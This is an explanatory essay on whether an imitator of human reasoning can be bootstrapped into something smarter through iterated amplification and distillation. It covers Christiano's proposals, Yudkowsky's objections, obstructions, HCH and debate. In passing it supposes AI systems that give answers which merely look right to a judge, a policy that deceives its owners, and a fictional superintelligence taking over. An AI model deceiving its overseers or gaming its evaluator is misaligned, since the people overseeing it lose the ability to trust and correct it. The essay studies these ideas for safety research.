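# From imitating human reasoning to exceeding it: the bootstrapping argument and how hard the step is

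## What it means to imitate human reasoning and to amplify it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out by learning to predict text that people wrote. A program that predicts such text well can also produce it, including text in which a person works through a problem. Since at least 2016, researchers in AI safety have asked what would follow if such a program came to match human reasoning. One answer is that a smarter system would then be easy to build. Its builders could run many copies of the program together, train a new program to imitate what the group produces, and repeat the process with the new program. This cycle is called bootstrapping. The opposite answer is that running more copies of a program that imitates a person does not produce anything smarter than a person. Judging between the two requires knowing something about how the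 training works and what "smarter" might mean.

### Training by prediction

Training starts from a large collection of text. In the procedure that lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) set out, the model has to predict the next word at each point in the text, and an algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to shrink the error. Nobody needs to label anything, since the correct answer is whichever word the text has next. The prediction takes the form of a list of probabilities, one for every word the model can produce. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, but the difference does not matter here.)

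The error measure, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose the text so far reads "17 × 24 =" and the next word is 408. The loss is 0.105 if the model gave 408 a probability of 0.9, 0.693 if it gave 0.5, 2.303 if it gave 0.1 and 4.605 if it gave 0.01 (natural logarithms from Thomas, 2025, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20*). The loss is zero when the model gives the right word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

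Now suppose the collection contains this sum many times, and the people who wrote it down gave the right answer nine times in ten and wrote 398 the rest of the time. The average loss then depends on how the model divides its probability between the two answers.

| Probability given to 408 | Probability given to 398 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.470 |

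The model with the lowest loss is the one whose probabilities match what people wrote, mistakes included. In general, if *p* stands for the true frequencies and *q* for the model's probabilities, the average loss −Σ *p* log *q* is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the correct answer therefore has a higher loss than one that allows for people's mistakes. On a page full of careless arithmetic, the best prediction shifts somewhat towards 398.

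### From predictor to imitator

A model that predicts text can also generate it by sampling. The computer draws one word at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The well-trained model from the example will write 408 in about nine runs out of ten and 398 in the rest, just as the people did. It is therefore an imitator, which means a system trained to produce what a given person or group would produce in the same situation.

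A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows the model's probabilities. At 1 it follows them exactly. Above 1, as the Vassar slides show, the probabilities flatten towards pure randomness, and at 0 the computer always takes the most probable word. At temperature 0 the example model would write 408 every time, so it would be right more often than the people were and, strictly speaking, would no longer be imitating them.

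The same idea applies to actions as well as words. Arbital's *Against mimicry* describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does it. It is unclear what it would mean for a person to be in a computer program's situation, so the essay describes a hypothetical in which the user operates the machine by remote control, sending outputs in exactly the format the machine uses. The copycat predicts what the user would send.

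Some writers object to the word "imitator". Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting which mistake a person will make is a different task from making it. He compares the model to an actress who accurately reproduces someone's errors, which does not show that she is as error-prone as the person she plays. This is a fair point about the training task, and it bears directly on whether prediction has a ceiling. But a commenter on the essay noted that Yudkowsky goes from "the training task is a prediction task" to "the trained model is a predictor", and the second claim needs its own argument.

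Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same distinction through an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. Likewise, training a model to predict text shapes the model but doesn't settle what goes on inside it. The essay cites work by a team at the AI company Anthropic, which studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The team found that Claude represents the relevant quantities as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotation, a method that the description "next-word prediction" doesn't reveal. Calling a system an imitator therefore describes how its output compares with people's output, and leaves open whether its internal workings resemble human thought.

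Imitating human reasoning is complicated by the fact that published text often took hours or days to produce and leaves out the drafts and dead ends. Yudkowsky observes that a model has to predict each word of such text in a limited number of computational steps. To imitate human-level reasoning, it must therefore either compress the hidden work or write it out, as a person would on scratch paper. Imitating what someone would produce after a year on a problem is also a much greater achievement than imitating what they would say after a minute's thought.

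### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, scores the model's own attempts instead of giving it human examples to match, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If answers are checked with a calculator and only 408 earns a point, training pushes the model towards writing 408 every time. If nine in ten people wrote 398, a faithful imitator would also write 398 nine times in ten. The reward-trained model would still end up writing 408, provided it produced 408 often enough during training to learn from the reward.

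Paul Christiano, who proposed much of the amplification programme, argued in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that imitation is the more common of the two approaches. His examples were object recognition, translation and speech transcription, where systems copy human labellers, translators and transcribers. He considered reinforcement learning the most salient exception, along with game-playing programs that pursue an externally defined objective. He added that outside simple, well-defined domains, it is already hard to specify a reward that produces the desired behaviour.

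That survey is ten years old, and chatbots have since made the distinction less clear. Their developers first train a base model, which only predicts text, and then train it further with methods that include reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from people's preferences. Other methods fall between imitation and reinforcement learning. For example, a developer can sample many answers, discard the wrong ones and train on the rest by ordinary prediction. Each training step is then imitation, but discarding the wrong answers serves the same purpose as a reward.

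The difference between copying and reward also matters for safety. Christiano thought scaled-up imitation might stop working, leading developers to replace or supplement it, but he did not expect it to become dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could threaten humanity with extinction, and explain why they think each is wrong. If they are right, most of the risk comes from whatever developers add to an imitator to get past human level.

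### Three ways of being smarter than a person

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Chen (2023), in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the three forms to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

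A good imitator running on computers provides most of the first two, speed and numbers. Bostrom gives the example of a simulated brain running a million times faster than a biological one, which would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (just under nine hours). A language model isn't guaranteed to speed up that much, but faster chips and better engineering make it somewhat faster without any new idea about thinking. Adding more copies is easier still. A human expert takes decades to raise and educate, but a trained program is a file that can be copied and run on another machine.

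Running an imitation faster or in many copies has practical limits. Somebody has to pay for the machines, copies that work together have to communicate, and the job has to divide into parts. The reading-group guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one would. An imitation may also stop making progress over long periods. In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), one participant maintains that language models have no equivalent of people's open-ended learning over long periods. If so, a thousand simulated years of work could produce the same afternoon's worth of insight many times over, and Bostrom's millennium would not carry over to language models. The participant offers this as an assertion in a debate,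 not a measurement, but it identifies an assumption behind speeding up an imitation, which is that the imitation can keep learning as a person would.

Getting better thoughts is a separate problem, because an imitator is built to have the thoughts of the people it copies. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the standard illustration. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone because the work splits into pieces that one person can handle, but ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity for the first time would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. The physicist example is an untested thought experiment.

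The history of science offers something closer to data, though it is hard to interpret. Phil Goetz, a commenter under *Superintelligence 5*, reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000 on four different lists, and guessed that the number of scientists grew by about as much. He blamed poor organisation, saying that the scientific community cannot absorb what its members produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who worked on graphene, said that each publishable experiment in the field had to be harder than the last. Goetz had not published his analysis at the time, and lists of great advances partly measure fame. On either explanation, though, adding scientists produced a much less than proportional increase in major discoveries.

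In the guide's summary of Bostrom, the three kinds differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each can do straight away, but share the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. Large numbers of fast minds might therefore work out how to make better minds. The argument for bootstrapping needs something like this to be possible with a realistic amount of resources. Hardly anyone doubts that a human-level program could run fast and in many copies, so the dispute is mainly about whether, and how easily, speed and numbers could produce minds of higher quality.

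### Amplification, distillation and verifiers

Capability amplification means combining many calls to a weaker system, using some procedure, to get better answers than one call gives. The procedure can be a simple vote. If a model gets 17 × 24 right nine times in ten and its errors are independent, the majority of three runs is right 97.2 per cent of the time. The procedure can also split the problem, with one copy working out 17 × 20, another 17 × 4, and a third adding 340 and 68.

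Distillation means training a fast system to reproduce the output of a slower one that uses more resources. In the example, developers would train a new model on the voted answers until a single run did about as well as a vote among three. Distillation usually loses some capability. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes the distilled system as faster but slightly weaker, so amplification has to add more capability in each round than distillation loses.

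In Christiano's version a person stays in the loop. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* puts it in symbols: a human H, helped by many copies of the current agent Aₙ, forms the larger system Amplify(H, Aₙ), and the next agent is

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

Bootstrapping is the repetition of this step, with each round starting from the stronger agent of the last.

A verifier is anything that can tell better answers from worse, such as a proof checker, a test suite, the rules of a game or a trained judge. It matters most where voting fails. If the model gets the sum right only one time in ten and otherwise always writes 398, a majority vote of three lowers its accuracy to 2.8 per cent. If the same model makes twenty independent attempts, at least one will be right 88 per cent of the time, and a calculator can pick it out. Many questions have no such checker. For those, Arbital's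 *Approval-directed bootstrapping* proposes using the weaker system itself as judge, arguing that a weak agent with a long time to think can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself.

### What "easy" would mean

People who say it is easy to get from an imitator of human-level reasoning to a system that reasons better than people can mean four different things. The first is that the step takes little extra invention, because the known methods suffice once somebody puts them together. The second is that it takes little extra computation, which doesn't follow from the first, since a loop that any programmer could write may still need more computation than anyone can get. The third is that it takes little time. Bostrom's formula, as *Superintelligence 6* gives it, sets the rate of improvement equal to the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", his word for how hard it is to make the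 system smarter by applying effort. By that formula a difficult step can still go quickly if enough effort goes into it, and his scenarios for the passage from human level to superintelligence run from minutes or days to decades or centuries. The fourth is that the step brings little extra danger, so that people could trust the stronger system as far as they trusted the imitator it grew out of. A method might need little invention, computation or time and still add danger, for instance by rewarding answers that merely look right to the judge.

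## The argument that a good imitator can be built into something smarter

Suppose developers have an imitator that reasons about as well as a person. The argument that they could build it into something smarter has five premises.

1. A system imitates some reasoner, such as a human expert, at a cost its builders can bear.
2. Some procedure turns many calls to that reasoner into better answers than one call gives.
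3. The imitator can stand in for the reasoner in that procedure, and the answers still come out better.
4. A learner can pick up the procedure's results well enough to give them in a single call, losing less quality than the procedure added.
5. The new system can take the old one's place, so the builders can run the whole process again.

If all five hold, the process produces a system more skilled than the person it first imitated, though perhaps not by much. If the first round adds ten points on some scale of skill and each later round adds half as much as the round before, the total gain stays below twenty points no matter how many rounds follow.

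Paul Christiano developed the argument in blog posts from 2014 onwards and then in a paper with two colleagues at OpenAI. His main concern was safety, and he hoped that a process starting from human behaviour could replace a precisely specified goal.

### From a judge with help to a demonstrator with help

In the earliest version, from December 2014, a person whom Christiano names Hugh oversees an AI system named Arthur, which takes the actions that Hugh would rate highly. This gets difficult once Arthur is smarter than Hugh, because Hugh may not understand what he is rating. Christiano's solution was to let Hugh consult Arthur before giving a rating. Hugh also rates this advice, and he may consult Arthur again to do so, and so on without end.

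Nobody has to carry out the infinite regress, because Hugh gives only occasional ratings and a model trained on them predicts the rest. Arthur is a poor adviser at first, but as he gathers training data, he and Hugh together become a better judge, and Arthur learns from their improved judgments. Christiano expected this process to continue until it was limited by the available technology rather than the overseer's intelligence.

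The same idea works for imitation. *Against mimicry*, Christiano's Arbital essay about the copycat, addresses the objection that the user may be bad at the task. For example, robots already perform movements that would be very difficult for a person controlling them by hand. Christiano suggested that the AI should instead imitate a person who has an AI's help. One system handles the basic motions, the person uses it to demonstrate a complicated job, and a second system learns the whole job from the demonstrations.

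He knew that many safety researchers had dismissed mimicry because it seemed unable to get past human level. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* he granted that the best-known method of the time, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, can never outperform the expert it learns from. But an expert who uses AI systems can perform far better than an unaided person, and a learner can copy that performance. He wrote that it was a big open question whether this would make full use of the available AI abilities.

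In the robot example, though, the improvement comes from the first system's skill at movement, which somebody had to train by other means. A system that copies a team gains the abilities the team already has. If the helpers are imitations of a person, any advantage over that person has to come from how they work together.

### Salt and sugar

Christiano treated that problem separately in an October 2016 post on capability amplification. In the post, the weaker system is a policy A, meaning any rule for turning inputs into outputs. The goal is to use A to run a strictly better policy, A⁺, even if that takes vastly more time and computation.

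His example is a question-answering system that can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with a twenty-second limit asks it easier questions. The system answers that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, and that a litre of water will dissolve 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person compares the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times as soluble.

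The system already had all the facts, and the procedure brought them together. But the person had to work out what to ask, which the system could not do. The example shows a weak system getting help from a stronger one, so it is little evidence about the case where A already reasons like the person. In that case, the person contributes nothing that A lacks, and the improvement has to come from more time, more copies and a good division of work.

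Christiano thought these could achieve a lot. For concreteness, he allowed a day to produce each answer and assumed that A takes one second per run, which allows 86,400 runs in sequence and more in parallel. He sketched several ways to use them. In the simplest, one copy of A writes a hint for another, on the theory that it can't be hard to write a hint that is better than nothing. In a more elaborate scheme, a leader creates assistants and questions them. The assistants may create their own assistants and send each other pointers to further agents, so one agent can pass on more material than it could ever read. The most general scheme adds a large shared memory and lets any agent run programs on it.

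These designs existed only on paper. Christiano suggested testing them on people first, by finding out how much could be accomplished with a well-organised collection of one-hour sessions of a person thinking about a problem.

### The loop and its arithmetic

Distillation then turns the amplified system into the next model, Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)), and the process repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the simplest version imitative amplification, in which the new model is trained only to imitate the human and the current model working together.

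A made-up example shows why people find this loop promising. Suppose distillation is perfect, and H spends one hour on a question and can hand ten subquestions to the current system.

| System | What it imitates | Hours of human thought behind one answer |
|---|---|---|
| A₀ | H alone | 1 |
| A₁ | H with ten calls to A₀ | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 |
| A₂ | H with ten calls to A₁ | 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 |
| A₃ | H with ten calls to A₂ | 1 + 10 × 111 = 1,111 |

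One call to A₃ then stands for 1,111 hours of work, about 139 eight-hour days, by a hierarchy with three levels of delegation and ten helpers per delegator. Running the hierarchy directly would take 1,110 calls for every question, but the loop never does this. Each round uses ten calls and one hour of H's time per training question, so three rounds use thirty calls and three hours. After ten rounds, one call would stand for about eleven billion hours.

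Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method. The system X starts out answering at random, so at first H can answer only the questions that are easy enough to answer without help. X learns those simple answers, and H uses them to build slightly better ones, which X learns in turn. To save H's time, a second learner is trained to imitate how H breaks up questions and combines the replies, and it then produces most of the training examples in H's place. All of this runs continuously, so the answers X is trained to match keep improving as X improves. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. This version doesn't need a human-level imitator at the start, because the human-level skill in the early rounds comes from H.

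The table counts hours of labour, on the assumptions that more labour produces better answers and that distillation preserves the improvement. If A₃ is a network of the same size as A₀, it does about as much computation per word, so it can't redo 1,111 hours of work in a single call and has to find shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues expected this, and wrote that the trained system might solve a problem in a totally different way from the human's breakdown. Many problems allow shortcuts. An experienced doctor, for example, can recognise at a glance what once took a long examination. Finding the one key in a thousand that opens a lock may not allow a shortcut, in which case the distilled system would have to guess.

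Mistakes are another difficulty. If each of the 1,110 delegated answers is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the final answer depends on every one of them, it will be right about once in 70,000 questions. Members of real teams check each other's work, and few questions depend on every detail. Still, a procedure that works with careful people could fail with imitations that make only slightly more mistakes. The gain therefore has to persist when imitations replace the people, as well as after distillation.

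### If a learner can imitate something smarter

A stronger version of the argument starts from the learning method. Training a good imitator requires a method that can reproduce human reasoning from examples. A more powerful method could presumably reproduce the behaviour of something that reasons better than any human. A system trained this way would itself reason better than any human, at least as far as anyone can tell from its output. On this view, anyone who has the more powerful method has almost everything needed to build the smarter system.

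People have written down an enormous amount of human reasoning, but nobody has a collection of work by a mind that thinks better than people do. Fiction about such minds doesn't fill the gap. Cohen and Hutter consider an imitator that receives the opening of a story about a superintelligence taking over the world. It would continue the story as a human author would. The author can describe a strategy that succeeds in the story but doesn't know one that would succeed in reality, so a faithful imitator won't produce one either. Cohen and Hutter use this to argue that imitators are safe. The same reasoning implies a limit on capability, since an imitator of someone writing as a genius can reason only as well as the writer.

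For comparison, the hard part in chess was building a strong program. Anyone who has one can generate millions of its games and train another system to copy its play.

Amplification is meant to produce the missing examples a little at a time. When a person with ten assistants answers slightly better than the assistants do, the answers are new examples of slightly better reasoning. As OpenAI described the method in 2018, people break a somewhat larger task into pieces that the current system can already handle, and the system then trains on the finished solutions to learn to do the larger task without help. OpenAI contrasted this with expert iteration, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero, because iterated amplification has to build its training signal as it goes, while expert iteration reinforces one that already exists.

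The stronger version therefore proves less than it seems to. It assumes a powerful learner, and it relies on the claim that a team of imitators outperforms one imitator to explain where the learner's examples come from. It also doesn't allow a single leap to something vastly smarter. A learner with great spare capacity shortens distillation but doesn't improve amplification, so the examples in each round are still only as good as the current team can make them.

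### Exact imitation may be harder than superior skill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of optimistic plans for AI safety, replied to Christiano in 2018. Among other objections, he disputed the first premise, arguing that it is generally harder to imitate a skill exactly than to surpass it. Building a program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, is easier than building one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. Likewise, a human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because that would take all of the calculator's abilities in addition to the human's own.

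Yudkowsky applied this to people. A machine that could pass for a particular human under any amount of questioning would need all the abilities that human can show in conversation on top of its own, and would probably be smarter than anyone alive. So anyone who has a perfect imitator may already have the stronger system. The step from imitator to something smarter would then be easy, but only because the builders had already done most of the difficult work to build the imitator. The consequence for safety is worse, because they would have to trust a very powerful system before they had the tool meant to make such systems trustworthy.

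Christiano agreed with him about exact imitation. He had already written in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that the key problem with mimicry is that copying a behaviour is often harder than reaching the goal some other way, though he didn't expect this to get radically worse as AI improved. In 2018 he concluded that nobody should rely on perfect imitation. His scheme would need other protections, including a smarter overseer with some view of the system's internal workings, and methods for finding situations where the system is likely to behave badly. He expected the imitators to make plenty of mistakes, but aimed to keep those mistakes from turning into the pursuit of a different goal.

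Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against the claim about capability, because a member of a problem-solving team has to give useful answers, not make the same spelling errors as the original. Exactness matters much more for trust. Yudkowsky was willing to rely on a copy that behaved just like Christiano except for being five IQ points less clever, provided he could know that this was the only difference. A copy that people merely can't tell from a human doesn't provide that assurance, because it may differ in ways they can't detect.

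Before his paper with Hutter, Michael Cohen started an online discussion about using human imitators directly, without a loop. He imagined a household of people at a computer who respond to whatever appears on the screen. A system would learn to predict their keystrokes, and its owners would then run many fast copies to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. Cohen was pretty sure seven billion copies would be enough, thought he might be persuaded that a thousand would be, and wondered whether ten could earn the money to pay for more.

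Cohen's main critic in the discussion doubted that such imitators would arrive in time. The critic argued that a goal-directed system can model people as roughly as its task permits, whereas an imitator has to reproduce even the quirks and lapses that serve no purpose. The critic cited multiplayer video games, where programs trained on reward had reached human level before imitators of human players did. Cohen answered that programs in such games can assume that the other players resemble themselves, and that a system planning to act in the real world would have to model far more than one household. He thought imitating people and planning in the real world were about equally difficult. Neither had measurements of the general case, and the video-game evidence is only suggestive.

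The discussion also exposed a practical weakness in using imitators in place of people, because fast copies quickly build up a history that nobody has time to read. Cohen supposed that the people who provide fresh training data might review only the last hundred or so actions. Imitators trained on these people's data would behave like someone who keeps losing their memory and works from notes. He thought this would still be enough for many jobs. The critic doubted that someone in that condition could teach an imitator to write a program, since they would first have to work out what the imitator had been trying to do.

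### How a close imitation can be a useless one

Christiano's block-stacking example, also from *Against mimicry*, shows that a less capable imitator doesn't simply do the same job slightly worse. A person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds in 95 per cent of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5 per cent. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over in almost exactly the way the person does.

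By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, even though its trainers want it to stack the blocks slowly and succeed. Failing matches what the person does in one trial out of twenty, while stacking the blocks slowly matches nothing the person does. The loss used to train language models has the same property, since it depends only on the probability the model assigns to things people actually did.

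A language model could have this problem with mathematics. Suppose that published solutions go straight from the question to a correct answer, and that the model can't do this but could reach the answer in forty small steps. If nobody publishes those steps, the closest the model can come to imitating the solutions is to write an answer that looks right but is wrong.

The robot example did not persuade Cohen, who maintained that a good enough predictor with enough data learns as much of what the person can do as it is able to, and that failures like the robot's come from too little data or a poor approximation. In his view, wanting the machine to succeed some other way just means wanting safe AI in general. That is a fair defence of imitation as a goal, but it doesn't help developers whose machine can't match the person, which is the situation in the example.

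In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano tries to fix this problem by having the person perform the task in a way the machine can copy, while an evaluator program is trained to tell the two apart. For example, the machine may be unable to collect a certain star in a video game. If the evaluator learns to label any player who collects the star as human, a machine trained to fool it may keep trying to collect stars and score badly. The person therefore stops collecting stars and looks for another way to score.

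This only produces behaviour that both the person and the machine can manage. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the trained system can't move at all. Christiano still needed bootstrapping to bring the system from this lower starting level back up to what the machine could do, and he was less certain it would work here than with a system trained on a judge's approval.

### Which premises carry the weight

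Poor imitation can ruin the process at the start, and lossy distillation can cancel every gain. Even with both problems solved, the process would work only if a team of imitators did better than one. Christiano (2017) listed this among the open problems in a set of slides, where the requirement is that a human with an agent and extra time must outperform the agent alone. Christiano and colleagues called this the key assumption of their method.

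They defended this by comparing the copies to a human organisation, over which the copies have several advantages. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be split into parts that can be done in parallel. Training gives them no purpose except answering the question, so there are no office politics. If a city is comparing two designs for a transit system, for example, one copy can estimate construction costs while others look at breakdowns or at how well the routes serve different groups, and a person can weigh the results. They argued that this help doesn't have to be efficient, because if ten agents together do even 10 per cent better than one, that improvement can be used for training.

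The bootstrapping argument is too optimistic when distillation loses performance. If a team performs 10 per cent better than its members, and distillation keeps 90 per cent of the team's performance, the new system performs only 99 per cent as well as the old one. Human organisations are also weaker evidence for the argument than they seem, because their members know different things, while a thousand copies of one imitator share the same knowledge and blind spots.

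The team also has to keep winning as its members improve. Yudkowsky made this point with an imaginary network that plays Go a little better the longer it runs. Its builders could train a second network to start from the state the first reaches after a hundred steps and continue from there. If the original stops improving after a while, so will the copies, because the process has no outside source of information about which moves are better. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believed that people given that time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face.

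For the process to have no upper limit, there would have to be a threshold of general ability above which a person with unlimited time and memory, and equally able assistants, could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could solve. At least some people would also have to be above it. If no arrangement of human-level thinkers can solve a certain type of problem, the process meets what Christiano called an obstruction, and further rounds won't get past it. Getting somewhat beyond the best people requires much less, only a few rounds in which the team gains more ability than distillation loses.

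## How researchers on capability amplification judged the difficulty

Researchers have mostly judged the difficulty of amplification by looking for tasks it could never do, no matter how many rounds it ran. Christiano defined the terms for this search in *Capability amplification* (2016, reposted in 2019).

### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano starts from a class of policies that developers can run with little compute, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can do. He writes A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with policy A as with policy B in any situation likely to arise in practice. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, where A⁺ is the amplified version of A. It is also reachable if A can reach some policy B in the class and B can reach C. A chain of policies therefore leads from A to C, each no better than the amplified version of the one before. Each may be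 worse than that amplified version, which allows for losses in distillation.

An obstruction splits the class of policies into a weaker part and a stronger part, where amplifying a policy from the weaker part never makes it as good as any policy in the stronger part. The earlier example has an obstruction at 20 points. The first round adds ten points of skill and each later round adds half as much as the last, so a policy *s* points above the start amplifies to 10 + *s*/2. If *s* is below 20, the result is also below 20, so repeated amplification never reaches 20. Christiano wanted researchers to look for obstructions while also looking for procedures that overcome them, until the best procedure and the remaining obstruction matched.

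Even when a chain exists, builders may not be able to find it. Chris Leong, commenting on the post, noted that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one, so builders would need some way of choosing which policy to amplify. The definition ranks policies by how happy people are with them, not by how clever they are, so a brilliant policy that deceives its owners ranks below a duller honest one. Christiano's obstructions therefore limit the kind of ability people would welcome, and some of them might not limit raw ability.

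### Where repeated amplification ends up

Let H be what a person can do in one day with every tool except the AI. Christiano starts with an empty policy that never answers anything. Amplifying it gives a system made up only of calls to H, since the empty policy contributes nothing. Amplifying again gives a system that calls H and the previous system, which itself consists of calls to H. After any number of rounds, the result is still a way of organising copies of H.

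Under some simple mathematical assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, which further amplification doesn't change. Christiano describes this fixed point as very similar to HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom has copies to help them, and so on without end. No computer could run HCH, but it is an upper limit on what the loop can do, even with perfect distillation.

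Researchers can look for obstructions to capability amplification without using any AI. If nobody can design a way for copies of H to do a task together, nobody can design an amplification procedure that can do the task either, because designing the procedure is harder. Both of Christiano's hard cases are puzzles about how to organise people.

### A function stored in one brain

Suppose one person's brain holds a random function *f*, which assigns 0 or 1 to every possible sequence of bits. The only way to find a value is to read the sequence to this person at one bit per second and wait for the answer. A one-day amplification procedure lasts 86,400 seconds, so nobody taking part can finish reading out a sequence of 86,401 bits.

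Splitting the sequence among copies of the person doesn't help. It would help with a question such as whether the number of ones is odd, because two copies could each count the ones in one half and a third could add the counts. But when the function is random, its value for the first half carries no information about its value for the whole. Amplifying a system that knows *f* only for sequences up to a day long therefore produces another system with the same limit.

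How much this matters depends on what *f* holds. If it holds meaningless random bits, any other random bits would do as well. If it holds details of what the person values, Christiano thought a system could manage without them for a while. It could still understand that people want to avoid disasters, stay in control and keep up with their competitors, and it could learn the rest later. He saw a serious problem if *f* held knowledge of how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a rival system with that knowledge might outcompete the amplified one.

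### A textbook by authors who live for one day

In the other case, which is closer to real work, a group of people has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member has only one day and none has encountered calculus. Perhaps no reading could teach such a person general relativity in a day. The group would then have to explain the subject correctly without any member understanding it. Christiano thought this sounded hard. For experiments on people, he thought the most interesting obstacle was concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand.

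People can sometimes work with concepts they don't understand. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei gave an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Most readers can't say what a forgetful functor or a left adjoint is. But if told that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, they can see that the free functor is unique. The researchers expected this to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a judge who follows an argument this way could miss a hidden flaw.

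The textbook also requires somebody to think of the steps, not just check them. Christiano believed the gap between checking steps and thinking of them was probably superficial, because a group that can evaluate arguments finds it much easier to produce them together.

### Yudkowsky's challenges of 2018

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something that amplification couldn't do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error (how its slope changes) without writing out the Hessian, the huge table of numbers that describes the curvature in full. In his scenario, the workers are smart people who start knowing only arithmetic and can get as far as algebra by the end of their single day. He picked this invention because it has no obvious everyday comparison. Acceleration gives a beginner some idea of a second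 derivative, but he knew of nothing similar that would let someone without calculus design a training method.

Such people could still produce the method by acting as the parts of a computer. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary device that can carry out any computation by reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. People with pencil and paper can follow the same rules, so they could run an advanced AI program without understanding any of it. Yudkowsky compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine. But the method would then come from the program, which somebody would already have to have written. He couldn't see any other way for the workers to succeed, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel.

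Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far mental work can be divided into parts, and replied that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. He wanted to use simple, concrete tasks on which the two of them expected different results. He didn't mean trying Hessian-free optimisation, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

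Yudkowsky's imaginary Go network poses a different kind of problem. It stops improving after a while, and better organisation can't fix that. He contrasted it with AlphaGo, which searches ahead through possible moves, trains a network to predict what the search will find, and starts the next search from the improved network. AlphaGo also has a check that the imaginary network lacks, because the rules of Go settle who won and bad moves eventually show up as losses.

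Christiano still expected that people who each had little time could succeed if they collectively thought for long enough. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things. But as he understood the plan, each simulated person could work for only a day, because nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a month. This limit matters a lot. One person who studies for thirty years can learn calculus early and build on it, but a relay of 10,950 people with a day each stops advancing once reading the notes takes the whole day, unless they find a way to use results they have no time to understand.

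### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, gives a more hopeful picture. Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this algorithm can solve the problems in the class P. If it only has to check answers that a stronger system finds, it can handle a larger class, NP. If it judges a debate between two all-powerful debaters over a polynomial number of rounds, it can handle PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Recursive questioning, as in HCH, can also handle PSPACE if the hierarchy's depth is polynomial.

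One of the researchers' examples is counting the primes below a large number. The same method works for a small number such as 16, which has six primes below it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are seven, four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The opponent knows the second figure is wrong and challenges it. The debater must then split the three, say into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the opponent challenges the two. After four rounds, the debater must claim that a single number, such as 15, is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check that 15 is 3 × 5.

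In the amplification version, a person counts the primes in an interval by asking two copies for the counts in its two halves and adding the replies. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, this takes 1,000 levels of delegation, and each person's job is simple. But the full tree would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ people at the bottom, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. The trained system would have to give correct counts for the large intervals without anyone running the whole tree.

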